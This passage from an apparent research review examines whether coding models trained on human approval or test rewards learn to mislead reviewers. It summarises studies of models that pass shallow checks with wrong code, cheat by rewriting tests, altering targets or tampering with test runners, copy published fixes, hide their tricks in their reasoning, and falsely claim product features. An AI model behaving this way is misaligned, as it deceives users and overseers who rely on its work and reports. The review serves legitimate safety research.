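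Accuracy here means agreement with the voters, whether or not the voters were right. Zhuo and colleagues also did not have people vote on the same programs with and without running them. So their result shows that the output helps to predict votes, but it does not show that running code makes people's votes more correct.

Running the code very likely helps people judge it when the failure is visible, such as a blank page or a game that crashes. It helps less with a bug that appears only on certain inputs. Someone who runs `second_largest([9, 4, 7])` and sees the correct answer, 7, will be as willing to vote for the buggy function as before.

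### Comments, style and instructions

Raters of code care about more than correctness. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia collected human comparisons for use in RLHF, including 8,857 about code. The code raters, who had worked as software engineers, compared two answers and explained their preference in one or two sentences. The answers averaged about 2,100 characters of code and explanation. The researchers encouraged internet searches and banned help from language models. Their description of the process doesn't mention a time limit or a way to run the code.

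Of the reasons raters gave for their choices about code, 55.1% contained a word about correctness, such as "accurate" or "wrong", 54.0% contained a word about clarity or relevance, and 38.0% mentioned length or detail. A reason could count in more than one category. The correctness list also includes "complete", "missing" and "informative", so a rater could use one of its words without having looked for a bug, and the count misses reasons that made the same point in other words. Still, the figures suggest that a reward model trained on these choices would learn about presentation as well as correctness.

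A model trained on these ratings would learn some of its preferences from Nvidia's instructions to raters. Nvidia ranked correctness above clarity, but also asked code raters to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed established styles. Each pair had three or more raters, and agreement was high after the researchers removed outlying ratings and discarded the pairs with the largest disagreements. This filtering makes the data cleaner, but it also overstates how much the raters agreed.

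Programmers without such instructions do not agree that more comments are better. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) recruited 73 people with computer science degrees and backgrounds in software engineering. Three of them rated each of 2,944 pairs of Python programs, which were meant to work equally well but differed in comments, readability, computational complexity or how far the code was split into separate functions. The raters knew which of these differed and only had to state a preference on a six-point scale, so they did not need to run the programs.

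On average, two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.49 points for readability and 1.93 for comments. Two people picking numbers at random from the six-point scale would differ by 1.94 on average. This comparison is rough because the experts did not use all six numbers equally often, but it suggests that they had almost no agreement on when extra comments help. A reward model trained on such ratings would have little consistent preference about comments to learn, whereas one trained on ratings from people told to look for comments might learn a strong preference.

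The paper's example happens to show how little comments have to do with correctness. Two versions of a Fibonacci function differ only in how many comments they have. One expert strongly preferred the heavily commented version, and the other two preferred the plain one. As printed, both versions reject negative numbers but crash on 0.

Users also value getting what they asked for. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-IF*, looked for model traits that go with high ratings on LMArena, a website where visitors choose between two anonymous answers, usually by reading them. Its coding ratings draw on more than 800,000 votes. For 31 models, the researchers measured the share of tasks on which the code passed its unit tests and the share on which it obeyed an added instruction, such as a limit on line length or on the number of branches in a function. They then combined the two into one score,

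$$\alpha \times \text{instruction-following} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{correctness},$$

and looked for the $\alpha$ that best matched the ratings. On realistic programming tasks, the best value was 0.4 when they compared the scores with the ratings themselves, and 0.7 when they compared only the rankings. The mixture beat either measure alone. Considered separately, instruction-following matched the ranking better than correctness did on realistic tasks, and correctness did better on contest problems.

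The best mixture could not have done worse than either component alone, because $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ were among the options. The evidence is that it beat both by a clear margin and gave each substantial weight, though this comes from at most 31 data points. The voters also had not given these particular instructions. Models that respect a line limit are probably also better at doing whatever the voters did ask for.

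Someone who asks for a loop and gets a recursive function has a fair complaint, even if every test passes, so rewarding a model for following instructions is hardly teaching it to flatter. But following instructions can compete with correctness. Adding five style instructions to a task reduced the share of programs that passed their tests by about 6% on average, although none of the instructions changed what the program should do.

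### How explanations affect approval

There is good evidence that comments can mislead a model that judges code. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues trained models to choose between programs, normally with all comments removed. When they left the comments in at the judging stage, one model's accuracy in judging correctness fell from 63.0% to 59.1% and another's from 59.5% to 53.3%. They suspect that good-looking comments "decorate" faulty code. This matters for RLHF because a reward model, not a person, scores most of the answers in training.

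The evidence about people is less direct. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 34 programmers and nine real pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept ("merge") or send back. Participants saw each change on a web page with an AI reviewer's recommendation to accept or reject it. The recommendation appeared alone, with the reviewer's comments, or with comments and detailed explanations attached to particular lines.

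Participants trusted the AI reviewer most when it gave the fullest explanations, but followed its recommendation most often, 89% of the time, when it gave comments alone. The researchers suggest that long explanations may prompt people to question the advice. Both trust and agreement were lowest when the reviewer gave only a verdict. The amount of explanation did not significantly affect how long participants took. The experiment did not measure whether participants were right to agree. It also tested explanations from an AI reviewer, and explanations from the code's author could affect people differently.

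*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined how five coding agents described their work in 33,596 pull requests. OpenAI's Codex, the only agent that often used headings and lists, had 82.6% of its pull requests merged. GitHub Copilot wrote long descriptions and had a merge rate of 43.0%. Tidy presentation may have helped Codex, but Codex also made smaller changes, and people may have given the agents different kinds of work. Half of Codex's completed pull requests were merged or closed within about a minute, which is hardly enough time for a review, so perhaps people had checked the work before the agent submitted it. Cursor, the politest agent, drew the largest share of negative comments but had the second-highest merge rate, so politeness does not seem to explain much about how people responded.

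Programmers say they are suspicious of AI-written changes. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reported lower initial trust in them, and before approving one they gave more weight to independent reasoning than to tests or explanations. Another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that when changes had passed a project's automated checks, reviewers were less willing to accept an AI's change without further explanation than a person's. For refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI's version lower and 21 rated it higher. Respondents' experience made no detectable difference.

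These are self-reports, and busy reviewers may be less strict in practice. The demand for explanations could lead models to explain their changes honestly, but a persuasive explanation of a wrong change would also satisfy it.

Developers' responses to an AI reviewer's comments suggest that convenience matters as well. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 such comments on Python projects. A ready-made code suggestion was the best predictor that a developer would mark a comment as resolved, and developers acted less often on long, complex comments. But in discussions under unresolved comments, developers most often explained that the suggestion was wrong or that the original design was deliberate. A company that used such reactions as rewards would be rewarding convenience along with accuracy.

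This evidence doesn't show whether a confident explanation makes human reviewers more likely to accept incorrect code. An experiment could test this by showing reviewers the same wrong program with and without the explanation and comparing how often they accept it. The closest result is from Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, who found that judges were less accurate when the comments were restored, but those judges were models.

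### Defects that reviewers see and tests miss

An experienced reviewer can also be stricter than a test suite. The best evidence is *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It draws on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. For each problem, a model proposes a code change, and an automated grader runs tests to decide whether it solves the problem.

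METR recruited four maintainers of projects in the benchmark: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 problems. Of these changes, 265 had passed the automated tests and 31 had failed. The five models that wrote them ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

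The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally would. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus for reviews that their peers rated highly. They did not know whether a person or a model had written a change. They could not run the project's tests, but METR told them that the changes had passed an automated grader. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI.

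To check the maintainers' judgments, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On average, the models scored 35 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader before this correction, and 24 points lower after it. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

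Reviewers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so not all the rejected changes were broken code that had slipped through the tests. They rejected others because the change did not fix the problem or broke something else, which tests are supposed to catch. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasised these functional errors in its report of the study. The balance varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more functional rejections than its predecessor, while the main improvement in Claude 4 Opus was that changes that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality.

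Yes-or-no verdicts can also be strict. The maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written changes, yet rated 85% of all the human-written changes as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable, so much of the disagreement was about finishing touches. A reward based on these progress ratings would probably be less noisy than one based on the final decision.

The 31 changes that failed the tests are a small sample, but they bear directly on whether experts approve broken code. They covered 27 problems, and the maintainers approved a failing change on only one of them. METR uses this to argue that the tests seldom reject good code. It also means that the maintainers, without running anything, seldom approved code that failed. They accepted between a third and a half of the changes that passed, so they were far from the hypothetical reviewer who slightly prefers convincing errors.

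In the exceptional case, the tests may have been at fault. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. A maintainer can recognise a different but equally good solution, and a preference reward based on maintainers' judgements would reward that solution even though it fails the tests.

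The maintainers in METR's study knew their projects and had an incentive to review well. Most people who rate code for an AI company are judging an unfamiliar program for a stranger. METR also compared the maintainers' judgements with only one benchmark's tests, which don't represent all tests, and the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback. The study is good evidence that expert judgement adds something beyond passing tests, but it doesn't show how much of that judgement remains when a company collects thousands of quick comparisons from other people.

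### From ratings to trained models

Rating studies can identify the cues that a preference reward is likely to reflect. Correctness is among the strongest when raters are skilled and have time to check it. Clarity, adherence to instructions and the amount of detail also matter. But how strongly a cue affects ratings doesn't determine how much a model will change in response to it.

When a task is so hard that every program a model writes for it is wrong, raters can't reward correctness, even if they care about it most. If they still choose between the programs, they will choose the one that is closer to working or the one that looks better. When they can't tell which is closer, they can judge only by appearance, and training on their choices teaches the model to make code look better. An all-or-nothing test reward would give every attempt 0, so the model would learn nothing from the task.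 On an easier task, where some attempts work, the same raters would push the model towards correct code.

Training also changes the programs a model writes. The developers who preferred the wrong program in 6% of pairs were looking at ordinary mistakes, made by models that had never trained on those developers' choices. Only a training experiment can show how often they would choose wrongly after a model had trained on their choices.

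## The experiment that trained a model on reviewers' checks

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to write programs and another to answer questions about long texts. They paid people to judge the models' work before and after training. People approved more of the work after training, but hardly any more of it was correct.

The programming half of the study is still the closest controlled test of whether coding models learn to please reviewers at the expense of correct code. It is dated, though, because its model had 7 billion parameters and wrote solutions to contest problems, whereas the coding models of 2026 can work through large software projects. The model's training reward also did not come from human preferences.

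### Three rewards and a stand-in for the reviewer

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. True correctness, $R^*$, is what developers want. The human verdict, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the judgment of a person with limited time. The training proxy, $R^{\text{train}}$, is an automatic substitute for that verdict. They expected training to raise the proxy without raising true correctness. If people missed the same errors as the proxy, the model would fool them too, even though it had never been trained directly on their judgments.

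The programming problems came from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 unit tests per problem. A program counted as truly correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. The team first fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B to imitate reference solutions to 2,148 problems, then trained it with PPO on 2,165 problems.

To design the proxy, the researchers ran a pilot study of how their evaluators checked programs. The evaluators relied heavily on tests they wrote themselves, an average of 2.4 per program, and kept the inputs simple. The proxy therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those passed by the most programs from the starting model. A reward like this would give full credit to the buggy `sorted(xs)[-2]`.

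The team hired 20 evaluators, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and gave each ten practice programs. It dismissed those who cheated or were very careless, which left ten evaluators. They judged both models' programs for a sample of 250 problems without knowing which model had written each program, and nobody judged the same problem twice. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. The website blocked copying so that they could not paste the code into ChatGPT.

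Evaluators chose one of five levels of confidence that the program was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. The pay encouraged firm answers, since an evaluator who thought the odds were even would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty but $2 by saying they were unsure. The researchers therefore warn against treating the confidence levels as probabilities. The pay scheme was the same for both models, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

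### What changed after training

The question-answering half of the experiment used LLaMA-2-7B and two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of answers to the same kind of question, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). Given the text, the 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
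|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Questions, judgements of the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

In the programming half, the approval rate and the evaluators' error rate both rose by about 14 points, while the programs' correctness hardly changed. Nearly all the extra errors must have come from evaluators accepting wrong programs, because rejecting more correct ones would have raised the error rate but lowered approval.

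To calculate the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, Wen and colleagues used only problems that both versions of the model had failed. The programming sample had about 100 of these, so evaluators accepted roughly 30 wrong programs from the original model and roughly 48 from the trained one. Because the problems were the same, the increase can't be explained by the trained model failing on harder ones.

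There is moderate evidence that this was more than chance. Nine of the ten programming evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained, and a paired test gave p = 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If training had made no difference, at least nine of the ten would move in the same direction about 2% of the time. Both figures account only for variation among evaluators, so they don't show whether a second training run would have produced a model with the same habits.

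Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more varied inputs, so laziness does not explain the result either. They also remained cautious. Training mostly increased the number of wrong programs they rated 75% likely to be correct, not the number they were certain were correct.

### How the errors got past people

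The trained model's wrong programs could pass every test that an evaluator wrote, typically three to five, whereas the starting model's wrong programs usually failed the first one. For example, both models wrote wrong programs for a problem that required answering a series of queries about a list. The starting model put its logic in a small function called `check`, where evaluators could easily find the mistake. The trained model used nested loops and conditions with no separate functions. Evaluators struggled to follow this program, so they wrote tests instead, and it passed them all. But it passed only 26.8% of the full APPS tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program, which evaluators had caught.

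That example is striking, but in two others from the paper, the trained model's program passed more of the full tests than the starting model's did. In general, the trained model's programs did well on the inputs people were likely to try, whether or not they did better overall.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit the tests people write. A simpler explanation is that it got better at writing programs that handle simple inputs. Such programs pass almost anyone's simple tests, so the model didn't need to learn anything about people. The result for the reviewer is the same either way, but the simpler explanation makes the behaviour look less like manipulation.

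The change in style is harder to explain. In its wrong programs, the trained model used fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made the code harder to read. But the reward didn't depend on readability, so it didn't directly encourage confusing code. Perhaps programs that handle each easy case with its own condition tend to be hard to follow.

The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. One problem asks whether a cinema clerk can always give change to a queue of customers. The starting model's program checked the bills of the previous two customers with `b[i-1] == 25 and b[i-2] == 25`. According to the paper, evaluators easily rejected the program because this line goes out of bounds. But Python counts negative positions from the end of a list, so for the first customer the line would read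 from the back of the queue instead of crashing. The program was wrong anyway, but the example suggests that reviewers sometimes reject bad code because it resembles a familiar bug. When a model avoids that resemblance, reviewers lose this accidental help in catching its errors.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs by adapting a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had been used on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Given one flawed and one sound program from that model, the probe ranked the flawed one as more suspicious 99.3% of the time. On the model trained with the two-test reward, it did little better than guessing, even after the team tried many settings.

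One possible reason is that there was no hidden intention to find. The sleeper agent had learned to switch between sound and flawed code. The other model was rewarded for any program that passed two tests, so it could earn the reward without representing the remaining bugs. If it didn't represent them, it misled people only in the sense that they ended up with false beliefs.

### A reward made of tests

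In the programming half of the study, the reward came from the two simplest tests, which the researchers chose to imitate hurried reviewers. In this report's terms, that is a very weak execution reward. The model was not trained on human preferences, because the researchers lacked enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model.

The proxy's scores correlated with evaluators' verdicts at r = 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two evaluators' verdicts on the same program correlated at 0.63, so the proxy's two tests predicted a person's verdict nearly as well as another person did. The full set of tests correlated with evaluators' verdicts at only 0.49. This is a good reason to treat the proxy as a stand-in for these particular evaluators, who were asked whether a program was correct and mostly decided by running it.

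Whether a program passes two tests is only a rough stand-in for the ratings that companies collect. People who compare code for RLHF also reward clarity, comments and attention to instructions, none of which affects the test results. A model trained on their choices might have learned to write tidier code instead of the tangled code in this experiment. Good presentation might then have made its errors convincing, an effect this study could not detect because the models wrote programs without explanations.

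The control experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Wen and colleagues trained the same starting model for true correctness, rewarding only programs that passed all the APPS tests, and had people judge the results on 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness rose, which shows that the training method worked. The share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose much less than with the two-test reward. Evaluators also became more confident, and their confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

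Both programming models therefore learned from running code, but they differed in how thorough the tests were. The experiment shows that shallow checks can teach a model to make errors that get past people who check in the same shallow way. Preferences from human raters who check just as superficially could plausibly have the same effect, but this is an inference. The experiment gives no reason to think that a reward based on preferences is worse than one based on equally thorough tests.

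Weak tests did little harm in Zhang's later experiment with small models, which suggests that the thoroughness of the tests matters a great deal. Zhang used a benchmark's ordinary tests on short, fairly easy tasks, while Wen and colleagues picked the two easiest tests from a much larger set, on problems that their model usually failed. Wen's setup leaves far more room for incorrect programs to pass.

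Citations of the study often blur this distinction. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) calls the study the closest earlier result and summarises it as showing that models trained with human feedback learn to mislead evaluators. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a "performance illusion" in RLHF with learned reward models, and illustrates it with a 9.4-point rise in approval and a 1.8-point fall in correctness. That description fits, because the figures come from the question-answering model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. But they don't measure performance on code, and critics have since challenged the question-answering half of the study in particular.

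### Problems with the training set-up

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll planned to build on the study and noticed odd behaviour when they reran its code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), they argue that bugs in the set-up may account for much of the effect. They think the experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF rewards misleading people, though they don't dispute that training on human feedback can do so.

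The most serious problems affect question answering. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened texts lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the text. So the model could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward models could not identify it. When the critics reran the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

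The original researchers replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information because real evaluators can't read everything either. This point has some merit, but their human evaluators had the text and three minutes to search it, so a reward model with no text is a worse judge than the people it was supposed to represent. The paper also doesn't mention the restriction.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full text available to both models. They also switched to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they kept the new model and prompts but went back to the shortened texts, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell. The full text evidently allowed the model to learn to answer correctly. But changing the model or prompts was enough to stop the decline,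 so missing text alone does not explain the original result.

This replication weakens the question-answering evidence considerably, but it doesn't overturn the claim about people, because the critics didn't repeat the human evaluation. Their model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody tested whether readers would have caught the errors. The critics also covered only one of the study's three training set-ups.

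In the programming half, the same kind of shortening cut off 30–35% of the problem descriptions. A missing paragraph could keep the model from solving the full problem but still let it pass the simplest tests. The model could also write at most 384 tokens per program, which may have encouraged dense code and could help explain why evaluators found the code hard to read.

The control experiment probably used the same limits. If so, the limits alone can't explain the effect, because the model trained on all the tests improved and misled people much less often. The limits could still have made the two-test reward more harmful, so the size of the programming effect is uncertain, but its direction is fairly credible. The critics did not retrain the programming model. Its developers have published it under the title *Language Model Learns to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, so others could repeat the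 human evaluation with more than ten students.

### Later experiments that trained on approval

The most direct later comparison for code, *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), examines three versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct: the original, one trained on test results and one trained on the approval of a strong AI judge. The design is close to ideal, but the evaluators were all AI judges that read the answers without running them, so the study can't show what people would have accepted. Experiments that measured the effect on people have used other tasks.

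In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two shopping assistants that could see every product's features, though the customer could not. During training, a language model played the customer and chose between conversations. It chose immediately after the conversation for one assistant, but only after learning whether the product met its needs for the other. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one assistant or the other.

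People were about equally satisfied at first, rating the two assistants 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After they found out what they had bought, the rating of the assistant trained on immediate approval fell to 2.65, while the other's barely changed, at 3.71. The study also scored each purchase from −1, for a product that lacked a required feature, to 1, for the cheapest suitable one. The average was −0.16 with the assistant trained on immediate approval and 0.43 with the other. The study measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the product, and 64% did with the first assistant, compared with 23% with the second.

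This answers one objection to Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment, since the assistant had the facts and could have told the truth. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in a marketplace task. RLHF raised the share of top ratings to more than 80%, and all four kinds of misleading language it tracked became more common. But shoppers in these experiments could not check a claim before rating it, whereas a programmer can run the code. Waiting to see what the customer bought, which is rather like running the program before voting, removed most of the problem.

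Liang and colleagues trained their model on preferences that came from another model. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used human preferences, and its results are less alarming. Participants decided whether a short text was by a person or an AI, with the help of an explanation that listed features to look for. The team collected 18,891 choices between such explanations, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.6. People preferred the resulting explanations to those of other leading models 62.2% of the time. The team then measured how well people judged the texts with different explanations.

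| Explanation shown | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2% |
| From the untrained model | 51.2% |
| From the model trained on people's preferences | 54.0% |
| From the model trained on its own correct answers | 54.7% |
| From the model trained to help people decide correctly | 63.8% |

Training on preferences made the explanations more popular without making people's judgements worse. The difference between 51.2% and 54.0% could easily be chance, so popularity appears to have brought little or no benefit. The preferences contained almost no information about accuracy. When people compared two explanations of an AI-written text, one pointing to an AI author and the other to a human, they preferred the one pointing to an AI only 50.8% of the time. They tended to prefer an explanation that was much longer than the other.

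The model in this experiment gave no verdict of its own, so it had no wrong answer to defend. That may be why it did not mislead people more. A coding model that has just written a faulty program is more like the shopping assistant, because it could earn undeserved approval by describing the program persuasively.

Training on correctness did not make a model's work easy to judge either. The version of Qwen trained on its own correct answers identified 85.6% of the texts correctly by itself, but people who read its explanations scored only 54.7%. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already found something similar with school mathematics. Rewarding a model only for correct final answers raised its accuracy but made its solutions harder for people with limited time to evaluate.

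Kirchner and colleagues also trained a model to write wrong solutions that a smaller model would accept. People became worse at spotting the errors in these solutions as training went on, although the reward didn't use human judgments. This supports the central step in Wen and colleagues' argument, that errors shaped by a simple automatic check can also get past people. But Kirchner and colleagues deliberately trained the model to produce deceptive solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce them.

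The mathematics result seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' control experiment, in which training on correctness left evaluators better calibrated about programs. The likely explanation is that the programming evaluators could run the code, so they could learn something about whether a program worked without understanding how. Someone checking a mathematical solution has to understand the steps.

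## What models learn when tests are the reward

Wen and colleagues' model only had to submit a program, but a coding agent can often access the tests or the program that runs them. Training such an agent on test results could teach it to program better, to cheat, or both, and a rising pass rate doesn't show which. Researchers distinguish better programming from cheating by scoring each piece of work with both the check that determines the reward and a stricter check not used in training.

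Besides storing answers or editing the test file, a model can tamper with the tests by ending the run before any checks happen. It can also find and copy an existing fix, which usually works and doesn't involve tampering with the tests.

### Skill and cheating under the same reward

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task small enough to measure exactly both whether a model passes the test and whether it solves the puzzle. The model has to reach a target number by doing ordinary arithmetic on a list of numbers, using each one once. One file holds the puzzle and a space for the answer, another holds the test, and the model can rewrite either. It earns the reward when the test passes, plus a little for correct formatting. A separate program checks the answer against the original puzzle, and passing the test without solving the puzzle counts as cheating.

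The researchers trained eight open models this way with GRPO, on 4,000 puzzles. Six got better at the puzzles and didn't learn to cheat, although cheating would have earned the same reward. The other two learned to cheat, and one of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, eventually cheated on about 60% of the puzzles, always by changing the target to a number it could reach.

The six models that didn't cheat may have tried it too rarely for the reward to reinforce it, and a second experiment supports this explanation. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned these models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping only solutions that passed the test. About 1.2% of them were cheats, because o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. When the models then went through the same reward training, most began to cheat within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating 96% of the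 time, almost always by rewriting the test. Some models stopped solving puzzles they had been solving honestly. Llama 3.1 8B still didn't cheat, so a few examples of cheating aren't always enough to make a model cheat.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, mainly study how cheating spreads between agents, but they first had to train agents that cheat. They used four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 1,461 difficult problems from programming contests. The reward came from a leaky evaluator that loaded files supplied by the model, so a submission could interfere with its own marking. A strict evaluator, whose results didn't affect the reward, then ran the same program separately on the same inputs and compared the answers itself.

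In one set of runs, the prompt described three ways of cheating, with wording that ranged from encouraging them to forbidding them. The share of programs that passed the leaky evaluator rose for all four models, while the share that passed the strict one stayed near zero. Forbidding the cheating delayed it and reduced it a little.

These models learned to cheat and hardly anything else, but the problems were far too hard for them, so honest attempts got almost no reward. The runs show what a test reward teaches a model that can cheat but can't do the task, but not that a model would give up correct solutions it could find. *Countdown-Code* is better evidence of that, because some of its models did give up such solutions.

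In another set of runs, the prompt didn't mention cheating. Instead, Hu and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on synthetic documents that a language model wrote to resemble ordinary text about how testing tools work. All four models again learned to cheat. The two Qwen models also sometimes passed the strict evaluator, mainly by using stored answers. The strict evaluator couldn't detect these because it used the same inputs as the leaky one. A strict evaluator therefore needs hidden inputs as well as a separate run.

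The reasoning that the models wrote before each program was often misleading. They earned reward for its format but not its content. In about 30% of the Qwen models' cheats, and nearly all of those by Llama and Gemma, the reasoning either left out the trick or presented it as legitimate. A reviewer who relied on the reasoning would have missed these cheats, even though no reader had rewarded the models for sounding honest.

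Models can learn to cheat on coding tests without being told how. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on many different coding tasks that the researchers knew could be cheated, without describing any tricks to the models. They varied the tests so that no single trick would work on all of them, but both models found one that did. GPT-OSS usually thought about how to solve the problem first, and sometimes tried and failed, before writing something like "let's cheat". Kimi never wrote that it was going to cheat.

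EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, by contrast, reports that models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. The group trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 750 coding problems, paired with 26 kinds of exploitable checker and one secure checker. The gap between scores on the exploitable and secure checkers grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and part of it came from genuine attempts with bugs that the exploitable checkers had missed.

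The starting model seems to matter a great deal. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on 13 other kinds without asking for exploits. GPT-OSS-20B used an exploit in about 25% of cases, and Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%.

None of these rewards included a person's judgement or a model's prediction of one. The starting models could still have learned to seek approval in earlier preference training and carried the habit over to tests. The runs with synthetic documents largely rule this out as a necessary cause, because they started with base models, which had only been through pretraining, and added the documents and ordinary instruction examples before the test reward. Those models had read about the tricks, whereas Kimi and GPT-OSS had to discover them. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that models can learn to cheat on tests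 without a human approval signal.

### Copying a published fix

Companies that train much larger models report real gains in ability alongside the cheating. During reward training for Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the larger of two models improved from 58.4 to 72.6 on DeepSWE, a benchmark of software projects. But agents repeatedly copied published fixes. In many training tasks, a model has to repair a bug in an old version of a public project, and it can often download the real fix. One agent, working on a bug in the testing tool pytest, decided to see "if there's a more recent fix", installed a newer release and read its source code.

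Downloading an existing fix would be sensible for a programmer at work. It counts as a hack here because the task is meant to teach the model to fix bugs itself, and a bug in a user's own unpublished project has no fix to download.

Models can still find shortcuts after the obvious ones are removed. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks made by deleting a feature from a working project and asking the model to rebuild it. As the model improved, it found more elaborate ways to recover what had been deleted. It once worked out the format of a leftover cache file and extracted the description of a deleted function from it, and in another case it reconstructed a library's interface from compiled code. Both took considerable skill, so a model that programs better may also be better at finding leaks.

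Xiaomi's team removed leftover files and later project history, restricted network access, and then had a separate agent look for remaining leaks. The agent found many that the team had missed, so they repeated the clean-up until it found no more. Because the model in training might still find other leaks, the team also regularly reviewed the model's work and gave confirmed hacks a reward of zero.

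### What happened when Qwen penalised suspicious behaviour

*The Verification Horizon* measures the effect of such a penalty. The Qwen Team first used its model-based judge to remove faulty tasks. Training on the remaining tasks gave better results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. Faulty tasks were especially common among those the model never solved, so a task with no successes may be broken rather than hard.

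The team had also hardened the training environments by deleting project history dated after the task and cutting off internet access where the task didn't need it. It then reviewed how the model Qwen-Turbo behaved on the training tasks and how often each kind of behaviour coincided with a pass.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
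| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the program that runs them | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tailoring code to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Attempts that involved tampering passed less often than average, while those that retrieved the solution passed more often. The team concludes that hardening took away much of the advantage of tampering but not of retrieving solutions. The two differ because developers can lock a test file or delete old records before training starts, but they have a harder time anticipating every place a model might look for information.

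The table doesn't quite prove that tampering had stopped improving a model's chance of passing, though, because a model may tamper mostly when it is stuck. If honest attempts at those tasks pass 20% of the time, tampering that passes 41% of the time about doubles the pass rate, even though both figures are below the average for all tasks. Algorithms like GRPO train a model by comparing attempts at the same task, but the table pools different tasks. If models also fetch solutions mainly when they are stuck, the 72.3% understates how much fetching helps.

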